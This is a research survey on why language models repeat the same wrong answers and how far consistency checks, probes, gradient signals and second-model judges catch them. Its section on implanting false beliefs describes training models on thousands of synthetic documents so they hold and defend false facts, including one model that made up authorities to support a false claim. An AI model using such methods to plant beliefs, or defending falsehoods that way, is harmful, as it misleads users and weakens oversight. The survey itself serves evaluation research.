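Current models make fewer mistakes, but on some tests they repeat nearly all of them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 77 questions from the entrance exam for US law schools. The strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of questions, and their few errors were identical every time. The miss rate of this resampling check was therefore close to 100%, but the residual error rate was still low because the models made so few errors. For example, a model that misses two of the 77 questions and repeats both errors has a residual error rate of about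 3%.

A larger set of 1,037 practice questions gave a similar result. Taking the majority of GPT-5's five answers instead of its first one corrected only 18 answers. Small models gave five matching answers on only 35% to 45% of questions, and majority voting raised their scores by 4 to 5 percentage points. For one model with 7 billion parameters, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

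Reasoning may be part of the explanation. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with and without this mode across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. Reasoning also helps models solve many problems, so the ones they still get wrong could be different and harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that both modes got wrong, and the pattern held in all nine comparisons. On questions without a fixed list of options, the models produced only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning as without it.

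Reasoning makes a wrong answer more likely to recur across samples, which weakens resampling in particular as a check. A tester who sees five long, different-looking arguments for the same answer may take them for independent support.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several runners separately repeated an experiment on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-4.1, 28% of the distinct cases were wrong with full agreement for every runner, and 50% for at least one. These figures show that the errors recur, but they are not miss rates or residual error rates. Shuffling the options showed that a meaningful share of the agreement depended on an option's position in the list rather than on knowledge. A few questions also seemed to have ambiguous or wrong reference answers, so some of the "errors" may have been right. On AIME, a maths contest whose answers are whole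 numbers, confident errors were often spread over different numbers.

A better multiple-choice check reorders the options each time it repeats a question. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) did this with 1,700 questions, showing each one eight times and keeping only the answers that never changed. The paper reports how often those remaining answers were wrong.

| Model | Questions with the same answer all eight times | Of those, wrong |
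|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 80.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.5% to 76.5% | 19.0% to 20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 46.0% | 18.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.0% | 17.8% |

For models released in 2026, about one in five answers that stayed the same across eight reorderings was wrong. The models differ widely in how often they give a stable answer, but hardly at all in how often those answers are wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a stable answer on fewer than half as many questions as GPT-6.1-sol, and its stable answers were only slightly more likely to be correct. These questions were hard for the models, and the error rate would be lower on easier ones.

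On very easy questions, by contrast, many of the best models' remaining errors seem to occur on some tries and not others, so repeating a question would often expose them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they got a whole family right on every try only 86% of the time on average. All five scored 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for a success among several tries.

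The exam does not measure whether wrong answers match, so it gives neither rate. Its design also favours occasional errors, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Questions that a model usually gets right would therefore qualify, along with those it always gets wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weaker evidence about errors in factual knowledge.

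### Are more consistent models safer?

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether one can pick the more reliable of two models by running related-question checks on both and choosing the one that contradicts itself less. They used ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

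In their check, a model produces something with a certain property and then judges whether its output has that property. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that every original option is wrong, adds "None of the above", and then answers it. In another, it gives an example with a list of attributes and then judges whether they fit. A Gemini 2.5 model described the six-yard line on a soccer pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, and then rejected that description. The tests covered 491 concepts, and the scores are scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results were fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each, on average 92% of runs gave the most common result.

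They compared these scores with medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). One language model played a patient, another played a doctor, and other models looked for errors in the conversation. In one example, the model playing the doctor proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The researchers turned the mistakes into short questions, and medical experts confirmed 211 distinct mistakes. GPT-5.2 did best on these questions, avoiding 53% of the mistakes, and Mistral Large did worst, avoiding 13%.

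Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizure management. For each model and concept, they compared the model's self-consistency with the share of mistakes it repeated, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. More consistent models repeated a larger share of their mistakes. With a coefficient of 1.116, going from chance-level to perfect consistency multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about three. A more realistic difference of one standard deviation raises the odds by about 26%.

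The result comes from 440 pairings of a model with a concept, but the association appeared only between models, and there were at most ten models. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.66). For example, a model that was more consistent about seizures than about triage did not predictably make more mistakes about seizures. The medical analysis probably covered nine models, since an appendix says it excluded Gemini 3 Pro, and nine models with 49 concepts would make 441 pairings, one more than reported.

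With nine or ten models, any trait that differs between them could explain the pattern. One candidate is a tendency to say yes. In many of the tests, the consistent response is to agree that the earlier output fits the description, so a model with this tendency would score well. Such a model might also reassure patients too readily. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from consistency. Developers' training methods also differ, and several of the models are successive versions from one company, so they aren't independent cases.

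The way Proniakin and colleagues chose the mistakes could also have affected the results. They kept a mistake only if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 repeated it in an early test, which put those two models at a disadvantage in the later comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the most consistent models on several tests. GPT-5 still came second with 44%, so the filter doesn't fully determine the results. Mistral Large is an exception to the overall pattern because it made the most mistakes but scored below the ten-model average on most of the consistency tests.

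The statistical result is also fragile. It is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.036) after a correction for similarities among results from the same model, but such corrections are unreliable with so few models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model recognises that its own reasoning was incomplete, the coefficient fell by almost half and was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

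The study therefore gives good reason not to choose a medical model for its self-consistency, since the more consistent models it tested showed no sign of being safer. It is weak evidence that consistency makes a model worse, and no evidence that a given model's answers are more likely to be wrong when they pass the checks than when they fail. The study didn't measure the miss rate or the residual error rate.

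### How far the results for small models carry over

The lower bounds of 21% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B don't apply to current large models. Llama 3.1 8B is fairly small and was answering trivia questions from memory, and larger models know many more of the answers. If the miss rate stayed at 66.5% but the model got only 5% of questions wrong, the lower bound would fall from 21% to about 3%. Even if every wrong answer passed, the residual error rate would be only 5%, provided every right answer passed too.

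The rising miss rate probably carries over to stronger models, at least for resampling. Tan and colleagues observed it in models with up to 72 billion parameters, the strongest models repeated their few errors on the law school exam, and Althoubi found more matching errors with reasoning on. Figures from small models therefore probably overstate both how often a stronger model's passing answers are wrong and what share of its errors the check catches.

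How much the residual error rate has fallen in practice depends on the questions people ask. As models improve, people give them harder work, and on hard questions the 2026 models still got about one in five of their stable answers wrong. The overall error rate on a 2017 benchmark is weak evidence of how often models are wrong on that harder work.

Most of these studies also tested models without access to documents or web search, which many products now have. Search can correct a wrong answer from memory, but it can also return a page that is wrong. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding retrieved documents turned some stable errors into unstable ones, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Miss rates measured on models working from memory may therefore overstate the miss rate of a system with search, as long as the tester rewords the question.

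Someone who needs the residual error rate for a particular use can estimate it more directly by having somebody check a random sample of passing answers from that use against a reliable source. If 300 answers contain no errors, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the rate is around 5%, they need about 450 answers to estimate it to within two percentage points. This takes far less work than checking every answer, but it still requires somebody who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

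## How far a false belief holds together under deeper questions

Most of the measured rates of consistent error come from easy checks such as resampling and rewording. A wrong answer that passes them could still fail when a tester negates it, reverses it or asks about its consequences, and there is a simple argument that it must eventually fail.

### The collision argument

A false belief has false consequences, and a model that has learned from a lot of accurate text will answer questions about some of them correctly. So if a tester keeps asking about the belief's consequences, one of the model's correct answers will eventually contradict the belief.

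The model need not work out the consequences of a false belief itself, because the tester can write them out as a chain of statements, each of which follows from the one before. If the model accepts the first statement, which is false, and correctly rejects the last, then somewhere along the chain it must accept one statement and reject the next, even though the next follows from it. The tester doesn't have to know whether any of the statements is true, only that each step is valid.

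This works only if the chain ends in something the model gets right and each link holds without doubtful side assumptions. The model's answers also have to be fairly settled. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views weighted by probability, instead of a single coherent view. Suppose *g* follows from *f*, and the model gives 60% of its probability to a view that accepts both, 30% to one that rejects both and 10% to one that accepts *f* but rejects *g*. A tester who asks about them in separate conversations will get yes to *f* 70% of the time and no to *g* 40% of the time, so 28% of the pairs of answers will be contradictory, although only 10% of the probability is on a contradictory view. That helps the tester if *f* is false, but if *f* is true, a right answer fails the check. The paper adds that the most probable answer usually dominates in practice,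 which makes such contradictions rarer.

When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), *BeliefBank* used a solver to find the answers that clashed most with the others and flip them, which made the model's answers more accurate as well as more consistent. This works when most of the related answers are right. If many of the answers related to a false belief are also false, as with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same solver could keep the false belief and flip a right answer instead.

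### Three cases

The table counts one step for each link the tester has to supply between the false answer and the answer that contradicts it.

| False belief | What it can collide with | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Studies that found no extra arthritis | Two at most, if the model has learned about them; otherwise perhaps none |
| A former president is still in office | The limit on the president's term | Three, if the tester supplies today's date; otherwise none |
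| To double a number, multiply it by 3 | Addition | One, but none if the tester asks only about doubling |

If cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, people who do it should get more arthritis, and studies comparing them with other people should find this, provided the studies are large enough to detect the effect. A model that has read about the studies will deny that they found it. Many models probably have read about them, since people who write about a myth often do so to correct it. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) found that small changes of wording flipped models' answers most often on misconceptions and controversial claims, as expected if the training text contained both the claims and their denials. But a model that has learned only the myth, such as Model B, may never contradict itself, because little else it knows about joints depends on whether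 the myth is true.

Suppose a model's training text ends in mid-2025, and the president it names took office in January 2018 and left in January 2026. The tester can ask who commands the army, who appointed the finance minister or who lives in the official residence. Every answer will be consistent with the wrong name, because everything the model has learned about the government comes from before the change. The tester can expose a contradiction by saying that it is now December 2026, since the model's own answers about when the president took office and how long a president may serve then imply that the term has ended. This check depends on the tester supplying the date, and in a country without term limits even the date wouldn't be enough.

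Correcting this error can make the check results worse. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a model cannot distinguish an update that contradicts its earlier knowledge from a false fact. *MQuAKE* (2023) edited real changes, such as new heads of state, into the older open model GPT-J. With every method except ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled the edited facts almost perfectly, but it did much worse than before the edits on questions that combined the new fact with another one. For example, a model might name the new president but give the old president's spouse, and so fail a consequence check that the outdated model passes.

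The doubling rule from earlier computes 3x instead of 2x. It satisfies every check that compares doubles with other doubles, but a model that answers that double 4 is 12 should also answer that double 4 is 4 + 4, and that 4 + 4 is 8. False rules in science often contradict more of a model's other answers, because more depends on them. Suppose a model has learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius *r*, the pull has to equal the *v*²/*r* needed to keep it in orbit, so its speed *v* is proportional to 1/*r* and the length of its year, 2π*r*/*v*, is proportional to *r*². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 27 Earth years. It lasts about 12, which most models get right, so the false rule leads to a contradiction after two steps.

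How soon a false belief contradicts the model's other answers depends more on how many related facts the model has learned than on how false the belief is.

### Negation, inversion and ordering

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, compared GPT-4o's mistakes across different ways of asking for the same information. The model made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's wording or language. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single world model. If such inconsistency is typical of language models, many errors that pass a rewording check would fail a check that uses deeper questions. The study covers one model from 2024, though, and newer models may connect their knowledge better.

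Deeper checks also reject right answers, especially when they involve negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic questions, each worded in several equivalent ways. The model's answers were consistent for only 50% of the questions with nested negations ("it is not the case that no…"), compared with 84% for conditional fallacies and 100% for questions that chain several facts together. The result for chains is encouraging for testers, because it means a contradiction several steps from the original answer is less likely to be a slip of logic.

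Inversion means asking for the same fact in the opposite direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description first, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

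That experiment used facts the model had seen in only one direction. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, looked for the same weakness in ordinary pretraining, using relations that hold both ways, such as marriage. They counted how often each name occurs in the public training text of the OLMo models and asked OLMo2-32B yes/no questions about true facts from Wikidata. They tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact and counted it as recognised if the model answered yes to any of them.

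For 1,005 married couples, one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in the training text and the other's at most 1,000 times. The model recognised 70.9% of the marriages when the question began with the famous partner and 45.0% when it began with the obscure one. For siblings, the rates were 78.6% and 67.5%. When both names appeared often, the gap disappeared, and the rates for couples were 66.6% and 67.3%.

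The model failed the inverted question for at least 36% of the marriages it recognised in the easier direction, although all of them were real. An inversion check on facts like these would reject more than a third of the right answers. We don't know how many wrong answers it would reject, because He and colleagues tested only true facts. The check may still be useful for questions about well-known people and places, where right answers usually pass it.

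Ordering tasks can be checked for consistency without an answer key, because "before" is transitive. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair in sets of 20 dated items, in both orders, for 380 answers per set. They then looked for the order that best fitted the answers and counted the answers that didn't fit it (misfits). Based on their scores, GPT-4o had about 8 misfits for items from art, 26 for ancient items and 2 for recent ones. The reasoning model o4-mini had about 28, 28 and 7. Most of the smaller models did far worse. The method finds only an approximately best order, so the smallest possible number of misfits could be lower.

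Lin, Tao and colleagues did the same for the positions of US states and counted fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's comparisons as inconsistent. The map they drew from its answers had roughly the right shape but put some neighbouring states in the wrong places. These consistent errors passed a check of every pair.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses right answers to neighbouring questions to separate structured beliefs, which are connected with the rest of what a model knows, from isolated ones. Suppose a model gets each neighbouring question right 95% of the time if its belief is structured and 60% of the time if it is isolated. If the answers are independent, five right answers in a row multiply the odds that the belief is structured by about ten. Without an answer key, though, a structured false belief looks as good as a structured true one.

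### Implanting false beliefs on purpose

Researchers can create a structured false belief in a model and test how well it holds up under questioning. Early work made narrow changes to a model's weights, and the effects rarely spread far. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether changing one fact also changed the facts that depend on it, up to two links away, and found that with the leading methods it often didn't. Beliefs implanted this way would be easy to catch by asking about their consequences.

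In synthetic document finetuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a false fact as true, then train the model under test on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. Some were absurd, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Some were technical claims that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, and others were invented news events from just before or after the model's knowledge cutoff.

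The researchers then gave models tasks that never mentioned the implanted fact. A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Except for the most absurd facts, the implanted beliefs usually shaped the answers, even when the task was several steps removed from the fact. The beliefs also held in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents about them were in English.

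In one test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. The trained models mostly kept the false belief and often defended it with details from their training documents. Models given the false fact only in their prompt often gave it up.

More reasoning did not weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and told it to look for contradictions, using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its answer in at most 10% of cases, and on the more plausible facts it usually changed from the true version to the false one. In one answer it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose the implanted 450°F. Larger models held the implanted beliefs as firmly as smaller ones, or more so.

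The results for the absurd facts fit the collision argument. The model with the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it, so a tester who asked both questions would have noticed the contradiction.

Three features of the design probably make implanted beliefs more coherent than natural ones. First, before generating the documents, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, partly to settle awkward consequences such as how a new law of gravity would affect the length of the year. Second, they required the documents to agree with that description. Third, they varied the documents, which mattered a great deal. Models trained instead on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on questions about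 the fact's consequences. A myth that people repeat in one sentence is closer to the paraphrases, while an outdated fact comes with years of varied text that assumed it was true.

A smaller experiment found that beliefs often spread less. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to score statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true) based on the activations of two Llama 3 models. After the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on false baking advice, its score for the advice rose by 0.38, but its average score for 20 related statements fell by 0.02. Only one of three implanted facts clearly spread to its consequences in this model. All three spread in the 3-billion-parameter model, but unrelated beliefs also changed.

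Training on false facts also reduced how sharply the 8-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones in general. The gap between its average probe scores for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. An implanted belief may therefore avoid some contradictions because training has weakened the knowledge that would have contradicted it. The study doesn't show how often a tester would have seen a contradiction, because it measured probe scores rather than answers, and the related statements were only supposed to become more likely.

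Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, up to 10,000 of them, with each document preceded by its fact, and then tested it on new facts. They counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after 100 training facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the rate came close to that of models trained on documents about the tested fact, but belief was weaker when a user pushed back.

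In one example, the model also made up authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. More generally, a model that meets contrary evidence can keep a false belief by changing a side assumption, much as people do. The tester may then see a longer and stranger story but no contradiction.

### How many errors would pass

None of these studies took a current model's naturally occurring wrong answers, tested their consequences several steps out, and counted how many stayed consistent. The experiments with implanted facts show that a false belief can hold together under demanding questions, but the researchers chose those facts and wrote the background around them. Slocum and colleagues also scored each response by which version of the fact it matched and did not count contradictions between responses.

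Adding a deeper check can only lower the miss rate, so the miss rates for easier checks are upper limits on the rate with a deeper check added. The residual error rate can rise or fall. Of 1,000 answers to hard questions that the 2026 models kept through eight reorderings, about 800 would be right and 200 wrong. If a further check rejected 36% of the right answers, as inversion could for marriages between a famous and an obscure person, 512 right answers would remain. Rejecting half of the wrong answers would then lower the residual error rate from 20% to 16%, but rejecting only a third would raise it to about 21%.

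The evidence suggests that invented answers and isolated myths should mostly fail deeper questions, because the training text doesn't spell out their consequences. Outdated facts and mistakes that experts share should mostly pass, because a great deal of text does. No one has measured how common these surviving errors are among a strong model's errors, or how the miss rate changes with the number of steps from the original error. The early editing benchmark stopped at two links, and Slocum and colleagues describe their estimates as several steps removed without counting the steps. Plotting the miss rate against the number of steps would show whether it keeps falling or levels off. If it levels off, that level would estimate the share of errors that no further question of this kind can catch.

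## Whether other signals or other models catch the error

A tester who has run out of useful related questions can still examine how the model produced its answer. For instance, if the model assigned a low probability to its own words, that may indicate an error. The tester can also ask a second model, which may disagree because it may not share the error.

### Signals from the same model

Tan and colleagues tested four detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first uses token probabilities, on the assumption that a model gives lower probability to the words of a wrong answer. The second, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score. The other two are semantic entropy and a probe.

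For each model and question set, the researchers built two tests with the same number of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all consistent errors in one test and all inconsistent errors in the other. The table gives the AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.19 |
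| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors very well but does worse than guessing on most sets of consistent errors. A consistent error has entropy close to zero, while some right answers vary between samples, so they have higher entropy and look more likely to be wrong than the errors do.

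Part of this drop follows from the definition, because the label "consistent" and the detector both depend on whether samples agree. When Darshan and colleagues used disagreement between samples as the detector, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that didn't repeat and 0.34 to 0.55 for errors that did. They then kept the same labels but scored the responses in other ways, such as by how many words or how much meaning the full responses shared. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, though the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. They also trained a detector on how a diffusion model fills in the text of a single response. Its AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, so these errors can still be detected to some extent.

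Token probabilities can help separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model is very confident. *The Alignment Paradox* looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Resampling had an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model, close to guessing. The entropy of the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. The remaining probability can go mostly to one alternative or spread over many, and that pattern differs somewhat between right and wrong answers.

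Probes' performance drops less than semantic entropy's, but they may not be detecting truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something it learned, true or false. Probes therefore work well on invented answers but badly on errors that come from the same recall process as right answers. For example, a model that names Rosa Parks when the right answer is Claudette Colvin is following a strong association from its training text. The paper adds that such errors are more common on popular topics, where users may be less inclined to doubt the answer.

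### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a signal based on how firmly an answer is supported rather than how probable it is. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. They suggest that a fact learned from many varied contexts sits in a wide valley of the loss, where small changes to the weights make little difference, while a memorised error sits in a narrow valley, where the same changes have a larger effect, even though the model is equally confident in both.

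Measuring the shape of the valley directly takes too much computation for a large model, so the method perturbs the input instead. Suppose the model answers that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*.

1. A separate program picks out the name, so that filler words don't affect the result.
2. The method computes the gradient *g* for that name, which shows how the loss changes with the weights in the last block of the network.
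3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes a second gradient, *g*′.
4. The score is |*g*| × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)). The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so the score is high when the gradient is large and the noise turns it in a different direction.

To test the method on confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept the questions on which the answers mostly agreed. Across Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on three question sets, the method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, and semantic entropy's was 0.58 to 0.71. The method beat the best competing detector by about 0.12 on SQuAD, but by only 0.005 to 0.03 on the other two sets. The filter seems to have been looser than Tan's, because semantic entropy could not have reached 0.71 if the answers to each question had all meant the same thing.

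The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It may also flag rare true facts, which models tend to memorise from a few texts. Liew and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable when mistakes have serious consequences, because they regard such knowledge as fragile.

The theory suggests a more serious problem with popular misconceptions. People repeat myths in many different contexts, as they do facts that were correct for years before becoming outdated, and this repetition should produce a wide valley. If the theory is right, gradient sensitivity should catch errors memorised from a few texts but miss many that pass the most demanding related-question checks. The experiments did not separate these kinds of error.

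### The DECK taxonomy

Chauhan classifies errors by which detectors could find them. The taxonomy has four cells, whose initials spell DECK, based on whether a wrong answer stays the same across samples and whether the model gives its words a high probability. It covers three families of detector. Consistency detectors compare samples, token-probability detectors use the model's confidence in its words, and judges are language models that rate whether the answer is right.

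| Cell | Same answer each time? | Token probability | Can catch it | Miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Consistency, judge | Token probability |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | Judge with independent training | Consistency, token probability |
| Confabulation | No | Low | All three | None |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token probability, judge | Consistency |

Consistent errors fall into the entrenched and knotted cells. A tester who can see token probabilities has some chance of catching the knotted errors, but catching the entrenched ones requires a judge that has not learned the same falsehood.

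Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 15 detectors and 500 questions from each of four sets. Some of the agreement with the predictions is automatic, because the scores that define the cells also serve as detectors. The judge is a fairer test because it isn't used to define the cells. On Llama's answers to PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the consistency detector fell in the two cells where the consistency detector should fail.

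Another test used the popularity of the subjects in PopQA questions. As predicted, between 53% and 87% of answers about popular subjects were in the entrenched cell. But these percentages include right answers, which are usually consistent and confident too, so they are little help in understanding errors. The results for obscure subjects are more informative. When asked for the occupation of a little-known person, GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes gave a common answer such as "politician" and repeated it confidently. So a model can make a consistent error even when the training text contains no misconception about the person.

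The boundary between "high" and "low" is the value that best separates right from wrong answers for a given model and question set. The same answer could therefore be entrenched in one test and knotted in another. When Chauhan chose the boundaries on some of the data and applied them to the rest, 11 of 12 main results held, but the share of answers in a cell changed by up to 12 percentage points.

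The detectors also worked less well on the stronger models. On TriviaQA, the best detector in each family had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. One would expect this if stronger models' errors are more often consistent.

### Questions without an answer

In the hardest test, Chauhan used 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset and counted a response as correct only if it expressed uncertainty. The three models made something up 88% to 93% of the time, and nearly all the detectors fell to about chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True)'s AUROC fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33, so the model tended to be more confident in its fabrications than in its admissions of ignorance. The highest AUROC for any detector on any of the three models was 0.59, and no weighted combination of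 detectors exceeded 0.61.

When a question has no answer, consistency and token probability fail to catch the error because the models repeat the same invented answer with high probability. A judge model also fails, because it has no correct answer to check against and may not identify the question as unanswerable. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions beforehand and having the model decline them.

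These results are less solid than the earlier ones. A response counted as expressing uncertainty only if it contained a listed phrase such as "I don't know", so one that hedged in other words would have counted as a fabrication. GPT-4o gave only 47 responses that counted as right, which makes its AUROCs imprecise. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the consistency detector that Chauhan used to assign the cells gave every response the same score, so the 28% to 29% share of responses in the knotted cell is an artefact, as Chauhan acknowledges.

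Activations may still contain some information about the error. Chauhan trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B using TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. Probes on two earlier layers reached 0.63 and 0.61, but only the first was still distinguishable from chance after correcting for testing four layers. This was one simple type of probe on one small model, so a better probe might work.

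### A second model as the checker

The cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues uses a second model to check the first. The tester gives the question and the first model's answer to the second model, the verifier, and records the verifier's activations. A probe trained on those activations then scores the answer. The final score is

(1 − λ) × (score from the first model's probe) + λ × (score from the verifier's probe),

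where λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers pick the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers.

Adding the verifier improved the AUROC on consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and question set. The average gain was 0.08 when the probes were trained on the other question set and 0.06 when they were trained on the same one. The resulting scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. Consistent errors remained harder to detect than inconsistent ones.

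The next table compares verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions. All the wrong answers included are consistent errors. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined with the model's own probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

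The verifier's size mattered more than whether it came from another developer. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not depend on the first model. The small verifiers' results are harder to explain, since a model with 3 billion parameters can probably answer fewer of the questions correctly than the 7-billion-parameter model it is checking. Its probe may partly be detecting hard questions or the typical wording of wrong answers rather than whether the answer is true. These results come from one model and one question set, and the method needs labelled answers for training and access to the verifier's activations.

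Asking a second model to judge the answer avoids both requirements. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.67, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 0.84 on them. The advantage was smaller when the answers came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. On those answers, GPT-4o scored 0.57 and Claude scored 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 from GPT-4o's P(True).

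Judges are also biased towards models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that shares an error with the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right.

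### How often two models share an error

As noted earlier, only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B, but a second model may be a weaker check than this suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In HELM, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

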